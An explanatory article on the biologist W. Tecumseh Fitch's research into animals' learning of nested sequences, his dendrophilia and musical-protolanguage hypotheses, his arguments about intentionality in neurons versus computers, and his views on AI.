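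The monkeys could evidently tell the two voices apart, or they would have failed at the alternating pattern too. Runs of three syllables weren't the problem either, because the monkeys did no better when the researchers looked at AABB alone. Fitch and Hauser concluded that tamarins have a basic difficulty with hierarchical sound patterns. A day after publication, the linguist Mark Liberman (2004) objected in *Fitch & Hauser* that they had over-interpreted the result.

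But a listener can recognise AABB without any nesting, by counting the As and the Bs and comparing the totals. With strings this short, the listener can even just notice that the voice changes once in AABB and three times in ABAB. In the sentence about the mouse, each noun belongs to a particular verb, in the order A1 A2 B2 B1, so someone who only counted two nouns and two verbs would not know which animal ran. The tamarin strings had no such pairs, since any A could go with any B. Fitch and Hauser acknowledged in their paper that counting was one way to master the pattern.

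In *Does the mastery of center-embedded linguistic structures distinguish humans from nonhuman primates?*, Perruchet and Rey repeated the experiment with people. They learned the strings as the students had, but did not use a nested structure. When the researchers changed the task so that only the nested pairs gave the right answer, people no longer learned it. Jun Lai and Fenna Poletiek found in 2011 that people can learn such pairs if they begin with short strings and work up to longer ones.

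The students' success therefore did not prove that they had mentally built nested structures. The monkeys' failure is still interesting because they missed a pattern that is easier than nesting, though a monkey may notice a change and not look. Fitch and colleagues pointed out in 2005 that there is no mention of recursion in the tamarin paper and that it was too early to generalise to other species.

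Harvard found Hauser solely responsible for eight instances of scientific misconduct, according to the dean's letter in WBUR's *Monkey Business* (2010). The US Office of Research Integrity found fabricated or falsified data, results or methods in several studies, as reported in the Federal Register's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2012). Hauser neither admitted nor denied this. Fitch did not co-author any published paper named in either document.

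### From starlings to crows

In a 2004 University of St Andrews press release on the tamarin study, *Monkeys unable to master complex grammar*, the researchers named songbirds and great apes as the animals to test next. Gentner, Fenn and colleagues soon reported a positive result in songbirds, in *Recursive syntactic pattern learning by songbirds* (2006). They used food rewards to train European starlings to tell AABB from ABAB, with rattles and warbles from starling song in place of syllables. Nine of the eleven birds learned to do this after several months of practice, Discover reported, and they also recognised new strings of the same kind. The team concluded that the ability to classify recursive patterns is not uniquely human. But a starling could have succeeded by counting the rattles and warbles, or by listening for a distinctive fragment of the string.

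Caroline van Heijningen, Carel ten Cate and colleagues tested this objection in 2009 with eight zebra finches. The birds learned the same distinction and could apply it to new examples of familiar sounds. The researchers then built the two patterns from kinds of sound the finches had not heard in training. Seven of the eight failed, so they had probably learned something about particular sounds. The eighth passed, but further tests showed that a simpler rule than recursion could explain its choices. Nobody had given the starlings this test, so they might also have used a simple rule, though the finch results do not prove that they did.

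In 2018, Liping Wang, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues avoided the counting problem by having macaques produce sequences. The monkeys watched a series of positions light up on a screen and learned to touch them in reverse order, so after seeing 1-2-3 they had to touch 3-2-1. The last item pairs with the first response, the middle item with the middle response, and the first item with the last response. Counting alone isn't enough to produce these nested pairs. The monkeys could also reverse sequences longer than those they had trained on.

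The main reservation is that the monkeys needed very extensive training, while preschool children learned the rule much faster. Reversing a short list may also rely on memory for positions and have little to do with grammar. Fitch nonetheless took the result seriously. He titled his commentary on it "Monkeys Break Through the Syntax Barrier", although he had earlier seen a fundamental limitation in the tamarins.

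In 2020 Stephen Ferrigno, Jessica Cantlon and colleagues trained three macaques to touch four brackets on a screen in a nested order, such as round-open, square-open, square-close, round-close, and then tested them on combinations they had not been trained on. They also gave the task to American adults, to young children and to adults of the Tsimane', a people of the Bolivian Amazon with little formal schooling. All the human groups tended to produce nested orders. The monkeys did so less reliably and needed extra training.

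Diana Liao, Andreas Nieder and colleagues repeated the test with two carrion crows in *Recursive sequence generation in crows* (2022). The crows did about as well as the children and better than the macaques. They also managed three pairs of brackets, which makes it harder to explain their success as just remembering which bracket usually comes first or last.

Arnaud Rey, who had repeated the tamarin experiment with people, and Joël Fagot argued in 2023 that the crows could have produced nested sequences by association. Ten years earlier, they and Perruchet had taught baboons to respond to the first shape in a pair by choosing the second. When the baboons saw the first shapes of two pairs in succession, they tended to complete the more recent pair and then the older one. This produced a nested order they had not been taught, because the more recent shape was fresher in memory.

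This is a good objection to the idea that crows have grammar, but if association and short-term memory produce nested sequences in baboons, they may also help produce them in people. Several animals plainly can produce such sequences, so the disagreement is then mainly about whether the animals represent one unit as being inside another.

Researchers have also recently returned to studying what animals do without training. Adriano Lameira and colleagues reported in 2024 that the long calls of male orangutans contain regular pulses made up of smaller regular pulses, and in 2025 his group described three such layers in orangutan alarm calls. They call this recursion. The layers certainly form a hierarchy, but producing them does not require the caller to match a beginning with its proper end, as a speaker must match "the mouse" with its verb.

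Also in 2025, Mélissa Berthet and colleagues found that wild bonobos combine calls in ways that depend on what the single calls mean, but these combinations are pairs with no smaller pairs inside them. In birdsong, notes form syllables and syllables form motifs, but according to *Labels, cognomes, and cyclic computation*, these groups lack the labels, such as noun phrase or verb phrase, by which a human listener knows how a unit can be used in a larger one. *Overcoming bias in the comparison of human language and animal communication* notes that the rules birds and whales follow in their songs also seem not to affect meaning.

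### The dendrophilia hypothesis

Fitch proposed his own answer, the dendrophilia hypothesis, in *Physics of Life Reviews* in 2014. The name comes from the Greek for "love of trees" and refers to the branching diagrams that linguists draw to show how phrases nest. He proposed that people tend to perceive sequences they hear or see as nested tree structures, far more readily than other species do. Fitch thinks we do this in music and visual patterns as well as in language. He connects it with Broca's area, a region in the frontal lobe that is much larger in humans than in chimpanzees and could supply the extra memory that trees require.

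The 2002 proposal treated recursion as special, while the new hypothesis treats a love of trees as special. Recursion needs a unit inside another of the same kind, with no limit, whereas a tree can be shallow and have different units at each level. In 2002 Fitch and his co-authors were looking for something peculiar to language. By their definition, a love of trees that also shows up in music would not belong to FLN, so FLN might be empty. The new hypothesis also concerns a difference of degree, and it includes an inclination as well as an ability. An animal might be able to build a tree after months of training and still never do so of its own accord.

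Fitch's group in Vienna used his first ERC grant to study the limits of the patterns animals can learn. In 2012 Nina Stobbe, Fitch and colleagues showed visual versions of the two tamarin patterns to pigeons and to keas, which are New Zealand parrots. With the whole pattern in view, most of the birds learned to tell the two apart and could do so with new shapes. But unlike people, they did not reject strings with unequal numbers of As and Bs, because they had learned a shortcut that did not require matching the numbers.

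In *More than one way to see it* (2015), Andrea Ravignani, Fitch and colleagues identified possible shortcuts of this kind. Keas mostly checked the edges of a pattern for pairs of shapes they had learned, while each pigeon used its own mix of shortcuts. No bird gave clear evidence that it had learned the exact rule. A group average above chance would have hidden this, and may have hidden the same problem in other animal studies with positive results.

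The group's monkeys and apes did well at an easier task. In a 2013 study led by Ravignani, squirrel monkeys noticed when the first and last tones in a sequence failed to match, however many tones came between them. Ruth Sonnweber, Ravignani and Fitch found in 2015 that chimpanzees could learn a similar relation between shapes. Common marmosets later showed some sensitivity to it too. Detecting one such match only requires remembering the first item until the end, which a finite-state grammar can handle. The experiments therefore showed that the animals could link distant items, but not that they could nest one link inside another.

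The boundary between these tasks also exists within language. According to *Can a bird brain do phonology?*, all known sound patterns in human languages stay at the finite-state level, while sentence grammar goes beyond it. Fitch therefore expects animals to find our phonology much less alien than our syntax. The results from Vienna fit this view, but most of the evidence for a limit comes from animals failing tasks, and an animal can fail because it is bored or because the shortcut works well enough to get the food.

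An animal that picked up nested pairs after brief exposure, and applied them to longer sequences and new kinds of material, would count heavily against the hypothesis. The macaques and crows did not meet this standard, because they learned by reward over many trials and only with images. Their success does rule out the stronger claim that no other species can produce nested sequences. Evidence about people could also undermine the hypothesis. Stefan Frank, Rens Bod and Morten Christiansen argued in 2012 that people mostly process everyday sentences as sequences, with little use of deep tree structures. If they are right, humans are less inclined to use such structures than Fitch supposes.

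Fitch has also left open how large the gap between species must be to support his hypothesis. A crow that needs ten times as many trials as a child might count for or against it. So far, most experimenters have given animals and people such different amounts of training that nobody can reliably measure the gap.

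## What does he argue about the origins of language and music, and about minds and machines?

Language requires the ability to learn sounds and build nested sentences, as well as something to say and a reason to say it. Fitch covers all of these in *The Evolution of Language* (Cambridge University Press, 2010), a book of about 600 pages for readers from any of the disciplines involved. He begins with the background they need in biology, linguistics and research on animal minds. He then reconstructs the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, follows the fossil record from there, and explains how speech evolved. The final part compares theories of protolanguage, a hypothetical communication system that human ancestors used before full language.

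Fitch divides language into signal, structure and semantics, or roughly speech or sign, grammar, and meaning. He argues that each has its own evolutionary history, so language did not begin at a single date. A parrot can learn the signal without the grammar, and a chimpanzee understands much about its world but cannot learn new sounds. Theories of protolanguage differ mainly on which part evolved first.

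### Words, gestures or song

The linguist Derek Bickerton argued that language began as a lexical protolanguage, in which people strung words together without grammar, much as toddlers do. The theory is attractive because even a few words are useful and each new one adds something. But it assumes that people could already learn spoken words and wanted to inform each other, and Fitch thinks these are two of the things that most need explaining.

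Supporters of a gestural protolanguage point out that apes control their hands much better than their voices. An early attempt to teach a chimpanzee, Viki, to speak failed. Allen and Beatrix Gardner then taught another, Washoe, manual signs, and Fitch told The PrimateCast that using signs was the great insight of the ape language projects. Deaf communities also have complete sign languages. But Fitch thinks the theory's central weakness is the difficulty of explaining why hearing people everywhere came to rely on speech if gestures can carry a complete language. Speech works in the dark and leaves the hands free, but these advantages do not obviously explain such a complete switch.

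Fitch prefers the theory Charles Darwin proposed in *The Descent of Man* (1871), that our ancestors sang before they talked. Their songs would have been learned and complex, and would have expressed feeling without words. Fitch calls this musical protolanguage. Other scholars have developed similar ideas. *Three evolutionary functions of human music* describes that of the archaeologist Steven Mithen, who derives music and language from a common precursor.

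Fitch argues mainly by comparing species. Learned song has evolved separately in several groups of birds and in whales, so evolution produces it fairly often. Learned song in human ancestors would also explain why humans, alone among primates, are so good at learning new sounds, an ability for which the other theories need a separate explanation.

The starting point could have resembled the singing of gibbons. These small apes sing elaborate songs to defend territory, strengthen the bond between mates and warn of predators. Their songs are largely innate. A gibbon raised in isolation still sings, and a hybrid of two species sings a hybrid song. In the same interview, Fitch suggested that if our australopithecine ancestors sang as gibbons do, those who could learn new songs or copy other sounds would have had an advantage.

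The comparative evidence supports the first step of this theory much better than the second. Songbirds and whales have been learning songs for millions of years, and none is known to have developed anything like language from them.

### From song to meaning

The main difficulty for a musical protolanguage is that listeners can learn from a melody who is singing and in what mood, but not that there is a leopard by the river. Darwin suggested that the first words came from imitating natural sounds, animal calls and people's own cries, with the help of gestures. Fitch adds an idea from the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen, who thought that whole sung phrases first became attached to whole situations and that people later broke the phrases into words.

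Suppose people use one phrase when sharing meat and another when fetching it, and both happen to contain the syllable "ba". A child might conclude that "ba" means meat and start using it in new phrases. In computer simulations by the linguist Simon Kirby and others, a code broke up into meaningful parts in roughly this way when each generation of learners heard only some of the previous generation's phrases.

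The linguist Maggie Tallerman objected in 2007 that "ba" would also turn up in phrases that have nothing to do with meat, so a learner would meet at least as much evidence against the rule as for it. The simulations only partly answer her objection, because their programmers gave the learners meanings already divided into parts and a tendency to look for regularities. If our ancestors also started with these, they already had much of what the theory has to explain.

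Even with words, our ancestors needed a motive for sharing what they knew. Fitch calls this motive *Mitteilungsbedürfnis*, German for the need to tell others what is on one's mind. Four-year-olds show it when they run around pointing at things and naming them. The bonobos Kanzi and Panbanisha both learned to communicate with a keyboard of symbols, but they did not tell each other what they had eaten for breakfast. Fitch has no doubt that Kanzi knew what he had eaten. He thinks apes lack the drive to share such information, though a system designed by humans for talking to humans may be a poor test of what bonobos want to tell each other.

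The drive to share information is puzzling because the listener benefits while the speaker spends time and may give away an advantage. Speakers can also lie, and if they do so often enough, listeners should ignore them. Courtship is a poor explanation because traits that evolve for attracting mates usually differ between the sexes and appear at puberty, whereas girls and boys both learn to talk as small children.

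In a 2004 essay on "mother tongues", Fitch proposed that meaningful communication first evolved among relatives. He relied on a rule from the biologist William Hamilton, by which natural selection favours helping a relative when

rb > c

Here c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the relative, and r is their relatedness, which is 1/2 for a parent and child and 1/8 for first cousins. Selection therefore favours a mother warning her child about a snake if the child gains more than twice what she loses. For a cousin, the gain must be more than eight times the loss. Relatives also have less reason to deceive each other, so a listener can more safely believe them. Human children depend on adults for many years and have a lot to learn, so the benefit of sharing information with them is unusually large. People could later have begun sharing information with non-relatives who did the same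 in return.

Honeybees fit this idea well. The workers in a hive are close relatives, and a forager dances to tell the others where food is. But young chimpanzees also depend on their mothers for years, and chimpanzees have not evolved language. Kinship can explain why honest information was worth sharing, but not why only our ancestors developed such an open-ended way of sharing it. Fitch's musical stage supplies part of the answer, because it would have given our ancestors a flexible voice before they had much information to convey with it.

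Fitch has suggested using genetics to test whether song came before meaning. If it did, gene variants that help with vocal control should have spread through the population earlier than those that help with meaning. The best-known candidate gene, *FOXP2*, shows how difficult the test is. People with a damaged copy have trouble with the mouth movements of speech, and in 2002 geneticists estimated that the human version had spread within the last 200,000 years. Others later found the same version in Neanderthals, and in 2018 a larger study found no sign of a recent spread. Most of the other genes involved are unknown.

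### Music and social bonding

If our ancestors sang before they spoke, singing must have had some benefit, which Darwin thought was courtship. *Music production and its role in coalition signaling during foraging contexts* points out that courtship does not explain why children make music, or why people also make it at work, in mourning and before war. Fitch classes humans with species such as parrots, dolphins and orcas, in which both sexes learn sounds and use them to keep the group together, rather than with species in which mostly males learn songs, to attract mates or hold territory.

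In 2021 Patrick Savage, Fitch and five colleagues developed this view in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, arguing that the human capacity for music evolved because making music together strengthens social bonds. People may have started making simple music as a custom, before any genetic change. If those who were good at it formed stronger bonds, natural selection could then have favoured traits that made music easier and more rewarding.

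*Love songs and serenades* explains that other primates bond by grooming, but an animal can groom only one partner at a time, which limits the size of the group that grooming can hold together. Music reaches many people at once. Fitch told The PrimateCast that speech suits two people taking turns, while ten people can sing together and still hear each voice. This works because they share a beat and a scale, so each singer can predict what the others will do and add something that fits. Parrots do something simpler. Budgerigars that join a new flock adopt its contact call, and Fitch guesses that they find it rewarding when the others call back.

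Fitch said his musician friends found the hypothesis too obvious to need a long paper. He and his co-authors wrote one because evolutionary psychologists had dismissed the idea as group selection, the often-criticised view that traits evolve for the good of the group. Fitch rejects that description because bonding can also benefit the individual, who is better protected and better fed with more allies.

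There is good evidence that music brings people together now. Choir singers show lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and people who make music together report feeling closer. Researchers still disagree about whether oxytocin or endorphins are mainly responsible. Football also brings strangers together, though nobody supposes that humans evolved to play it, so music's present effect is weak evidence about its origins.

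Samuel Mehr, Max Krasnow, Gregory Bryant and Edward Hagen published a rival account in the same journal, arguing that music evolved as a credible signal, one that is hard to fake. A group can perform in close synchrony only if its members have practised together for a long time, so outsiders can infer from the performance that the group is united. A parent who sings to a baby cannot easily attend to much else, so the baby can tell from the song that it has the parent's attention. The four also asked why people should need music to bond, when natural selection could simply have made them bond more readily.

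That is a fair question, and the pleasure of singing does not answer it. A better answer is that the alternatives are slow. Grooming takes time with each partner, while a shared rhythm lets a large group coordinate quickly. The signalling account is also incomplete, because it explains performances for rivals and babies better than it explains music in which everyone takes part and there is no audience, which Fitch considers the most typical case.

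If music evolved for bonding, its main effects should be on the performers. If it evolved for signalling, listeners should be able to judge from a performance how strong the performers' alliance is, and groups should perform most when outsiders are listening. Both accounts could be partly right, since a performance that takes months of practice may strengthen a group as well as advertise it. *Love songs and serenades* treats signalling as a possible component of bonding. *The origins and function of musical performance* suggests that when a trait has attracted so many explanations, some probably describe its function and others its side benefits. Lullabies might even have come first. *Musicality in human vocal communication* derives a music-like protolanguage from communication between parents and infants, which would also fit Fitch's idea that meaning began in the family.

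In a 2025 review in *Science*, "What enables human language? A biocultural framework", Inbal Arnon, Fitch and colleagues argued that language depends on several abilities with different evolutionary histories, including vocal learning, the ability to build structure and the motivation to share information. The review's approach is close to that of the 2010 book but gives more weight to culture. Languages also acquire structure as each generation learns them from the last, so biologists need not find a gene or a selective advantage for every feature of grammar.

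### Thought without language

Fitch does not think an animal needs language to have a mind, so he can treat the urge to share information as a separate problem. In the interview he rejected the assumption that communication is the "royal road" to cognition. Apes use tools, find their way over long distances and keep track of what others know, yet their natural signals seem to him much like those of a dog or cat. He also warned primatologists against treating monkeys and apes as little humans. He finds the differences between a marmoset and a macaque as interesting as the resemblance of either to us.

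He is much less generous to computers. His reason involves intentionality, the property that makes a thought or symbol about something. A book is about whales only because people wrote it and can read it, whereas a person's thought about whales seems to need no reader. Philosophers call the kind found in thoughts intrinsic intentionality, and have long argued over how any physical thing could have it.

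In *Nano-intentionality*, Fitch (2008) looked for the origin of intentionality in single cells. An amoeba changes shape to engulf a bacterium, and a damaged cell rearranges its own material to repair itself. Fitch called this ability nano-intentionality and described it as a microscopic form of "aboutness", because the cell's changes serve its own goals. Neurons have the same ability, which becomes part of a mind when they join into a brain that can model the world and choose between options. On this view, an amoeba does not think, but nothing can think unless its parts have this ability or an equivalent one. Existing computers have no such parts, so their symbols mean something only to the people who use them.

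The philosophy blog Conscious Entities (2008) raised three objections to Fitch's account. First, the account relies mostly on the way neurons process information, which a computer might also do. Second, a computer could simulate the amoeba molecule by molecule. Third, we may be reading purpose into the amoeba. A snowbank is well suited to producing an avalanche, but it is not about avalanches. One reader replied that a cloud reacts to a second gust of wind just as it did to the first, whereas a cell can change its structure and so remember a solution. This distinguishes cells from clouds, but it does not show that the cell's structure means anything.

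The philosopher Daniel Dennett accepted much of Fitch's biology. In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) wrote that neurons compete for energy and raw materials, as their single-celled ancestors did, while a computer's circuits get all the power they need. He thought this might be why people feel that a computer could never care about anything. But he saw no reason why silicon should be a worse material for caring than organic molecules, and he suggested that a machine might be just as able to care if its parts had something to lose.

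Machine learning poses a more direct problem. In *Nano-Intentionality*, an essay for the website Edge, Fitch (2015) defined the ability he thinks machines lack as changing one's material form, and thus one's future computations, in response to events. When an artificial neural network learns, the computer changes the physical states of its memory chips, which store the numbers that determine the network's later output. If the network controls a robot, its actions affect what it senses and learns next. Fitch can reply that the wiring of the chips stays the same and that they do not change in order to keep themselves going. But then his argument depends more on self-maintenance than on changing form, which brings him close to Dennett. He would still have to explain why one thought is about a leopard and another about lunch, since neurons rearrange themselves in both cases.

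### What a single neuron can do

Fitch (2023), in *Cellular computation and cognition*, returned to the differences between brains and computers, this time asking how they compute rather than what their symbols mean. A unit in a standard artificial network multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds up the results and applies a fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

A real neuron receives its inputs on branches called dendrites, and their effect depends on where they arrive. Inputs close together on one branch partly cancel each other's effect. Suppose each branch can pass on at most two units of excitation and the cell needs three to fire. Four inputs of one unit each will not fire the cell if they all arrive on one branch, but they will if they are split evenly between two. An artificial neuron with equal weights gets a total of four either way. Because real neurons have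 many such branches, Fitch estimates that one neuron is about as powerful as a whole artificial network of the 1990s. He also cites experiments in which researchers stimulated a single cell in a rat's brain, causing about 14 electrical impulses, and the rat responded as if it had felt something.

Neurons may also store memories in more places than artificial networks do. Artificial networks learn only by changing their weights, which correspond to the strength of synapses, the contacts between neurons. But synapses change constantly, while some memories last a lifetime. Fitch proposes that the brain also stores information in the shape of dendrites, in the pattern of connections between cells, and perhaps in chemical marks that control genes.

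Fitch counts the combinations that 1,600 gene-controlling proteins could form if each were either on or off, and notes that they far outnumber the synapses in the brain. This comparison does not help his case, because 1,600 switches store only 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, and he estimates that the synapses of a single neuron store at least five times as much. His argument from the shape and connections of neurons does not depend on the comparison.

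The paper strengthens one part of the 2008 argument. In a neuron, the same structure computes, stores memory and keeps changing, so there is no clear division between hardware and software. But the paper also makes the gap between brains and machines look easier to close. If neurons matter because they perform richer computations, engineers can try to copy those computations. Fitch cites a proposal to build dendrite-like circuits in silicon that could use 400 times less energy.

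### His statements on AI

In the 2015 essay, Fitch wrote that "machines don't think" and that any intelligence they have comes from their makers. He worried that people would treat computers as if they understood things and hand over responsibility to them, not that AI would rise up. He named car navigation, electronic voting and the financial system, where several small faults in connected machines could add up to a catastrophe.

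Fitch also thought that computers were still "very far" from outsmarting us, a view that is now out of date. By 2026, AI systems outperform human experts at many intellectual tasks and solve problems that their makers could not. It is therefore also hard to maintain that all their intelligence comes from their makers. These advances don't by themselves settle his claim about meaning, because a system might solve a problem without its symbols being about anything to the system itself. But the same distinction undermines his reassurance about an uprising, since a machine that can win at chess without meaning anything by its moves could also do harm in the same way.

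By 2023 he called himself a wary AI enthusiast. He told The PrimateCast that deep neural networks are "incredibly powerful engineering tools" but not very good models of a human or animal mind. He was impressed that ChatGPT could translate between programming languages. He expected AI to help scientists work out what animal calls mean if they combine recordings of the calls with data on what the animals are doing.

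Fitch did not believe that AI could make sense of a thousand hours of orca recordings from the sounds alone, and he called the idea of a cat translator "nonsense". English and Japanese share a great deal of structure, and their speakers talk about many of the same things, whereas meows may contain no sentences to translate. Better AI would not change that, though it could show that some animal calls contain more information than he expects.

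His own group uses AI mainly to save labour. Students used to spend long hours watching videos of animals and recording their behaviour. In November 2025 the Vienna Business Agency reported that his team was training AI models on such videos and on birdsong to automate much of this work. It also reported that Fitch expected AI to change science fundamentally.
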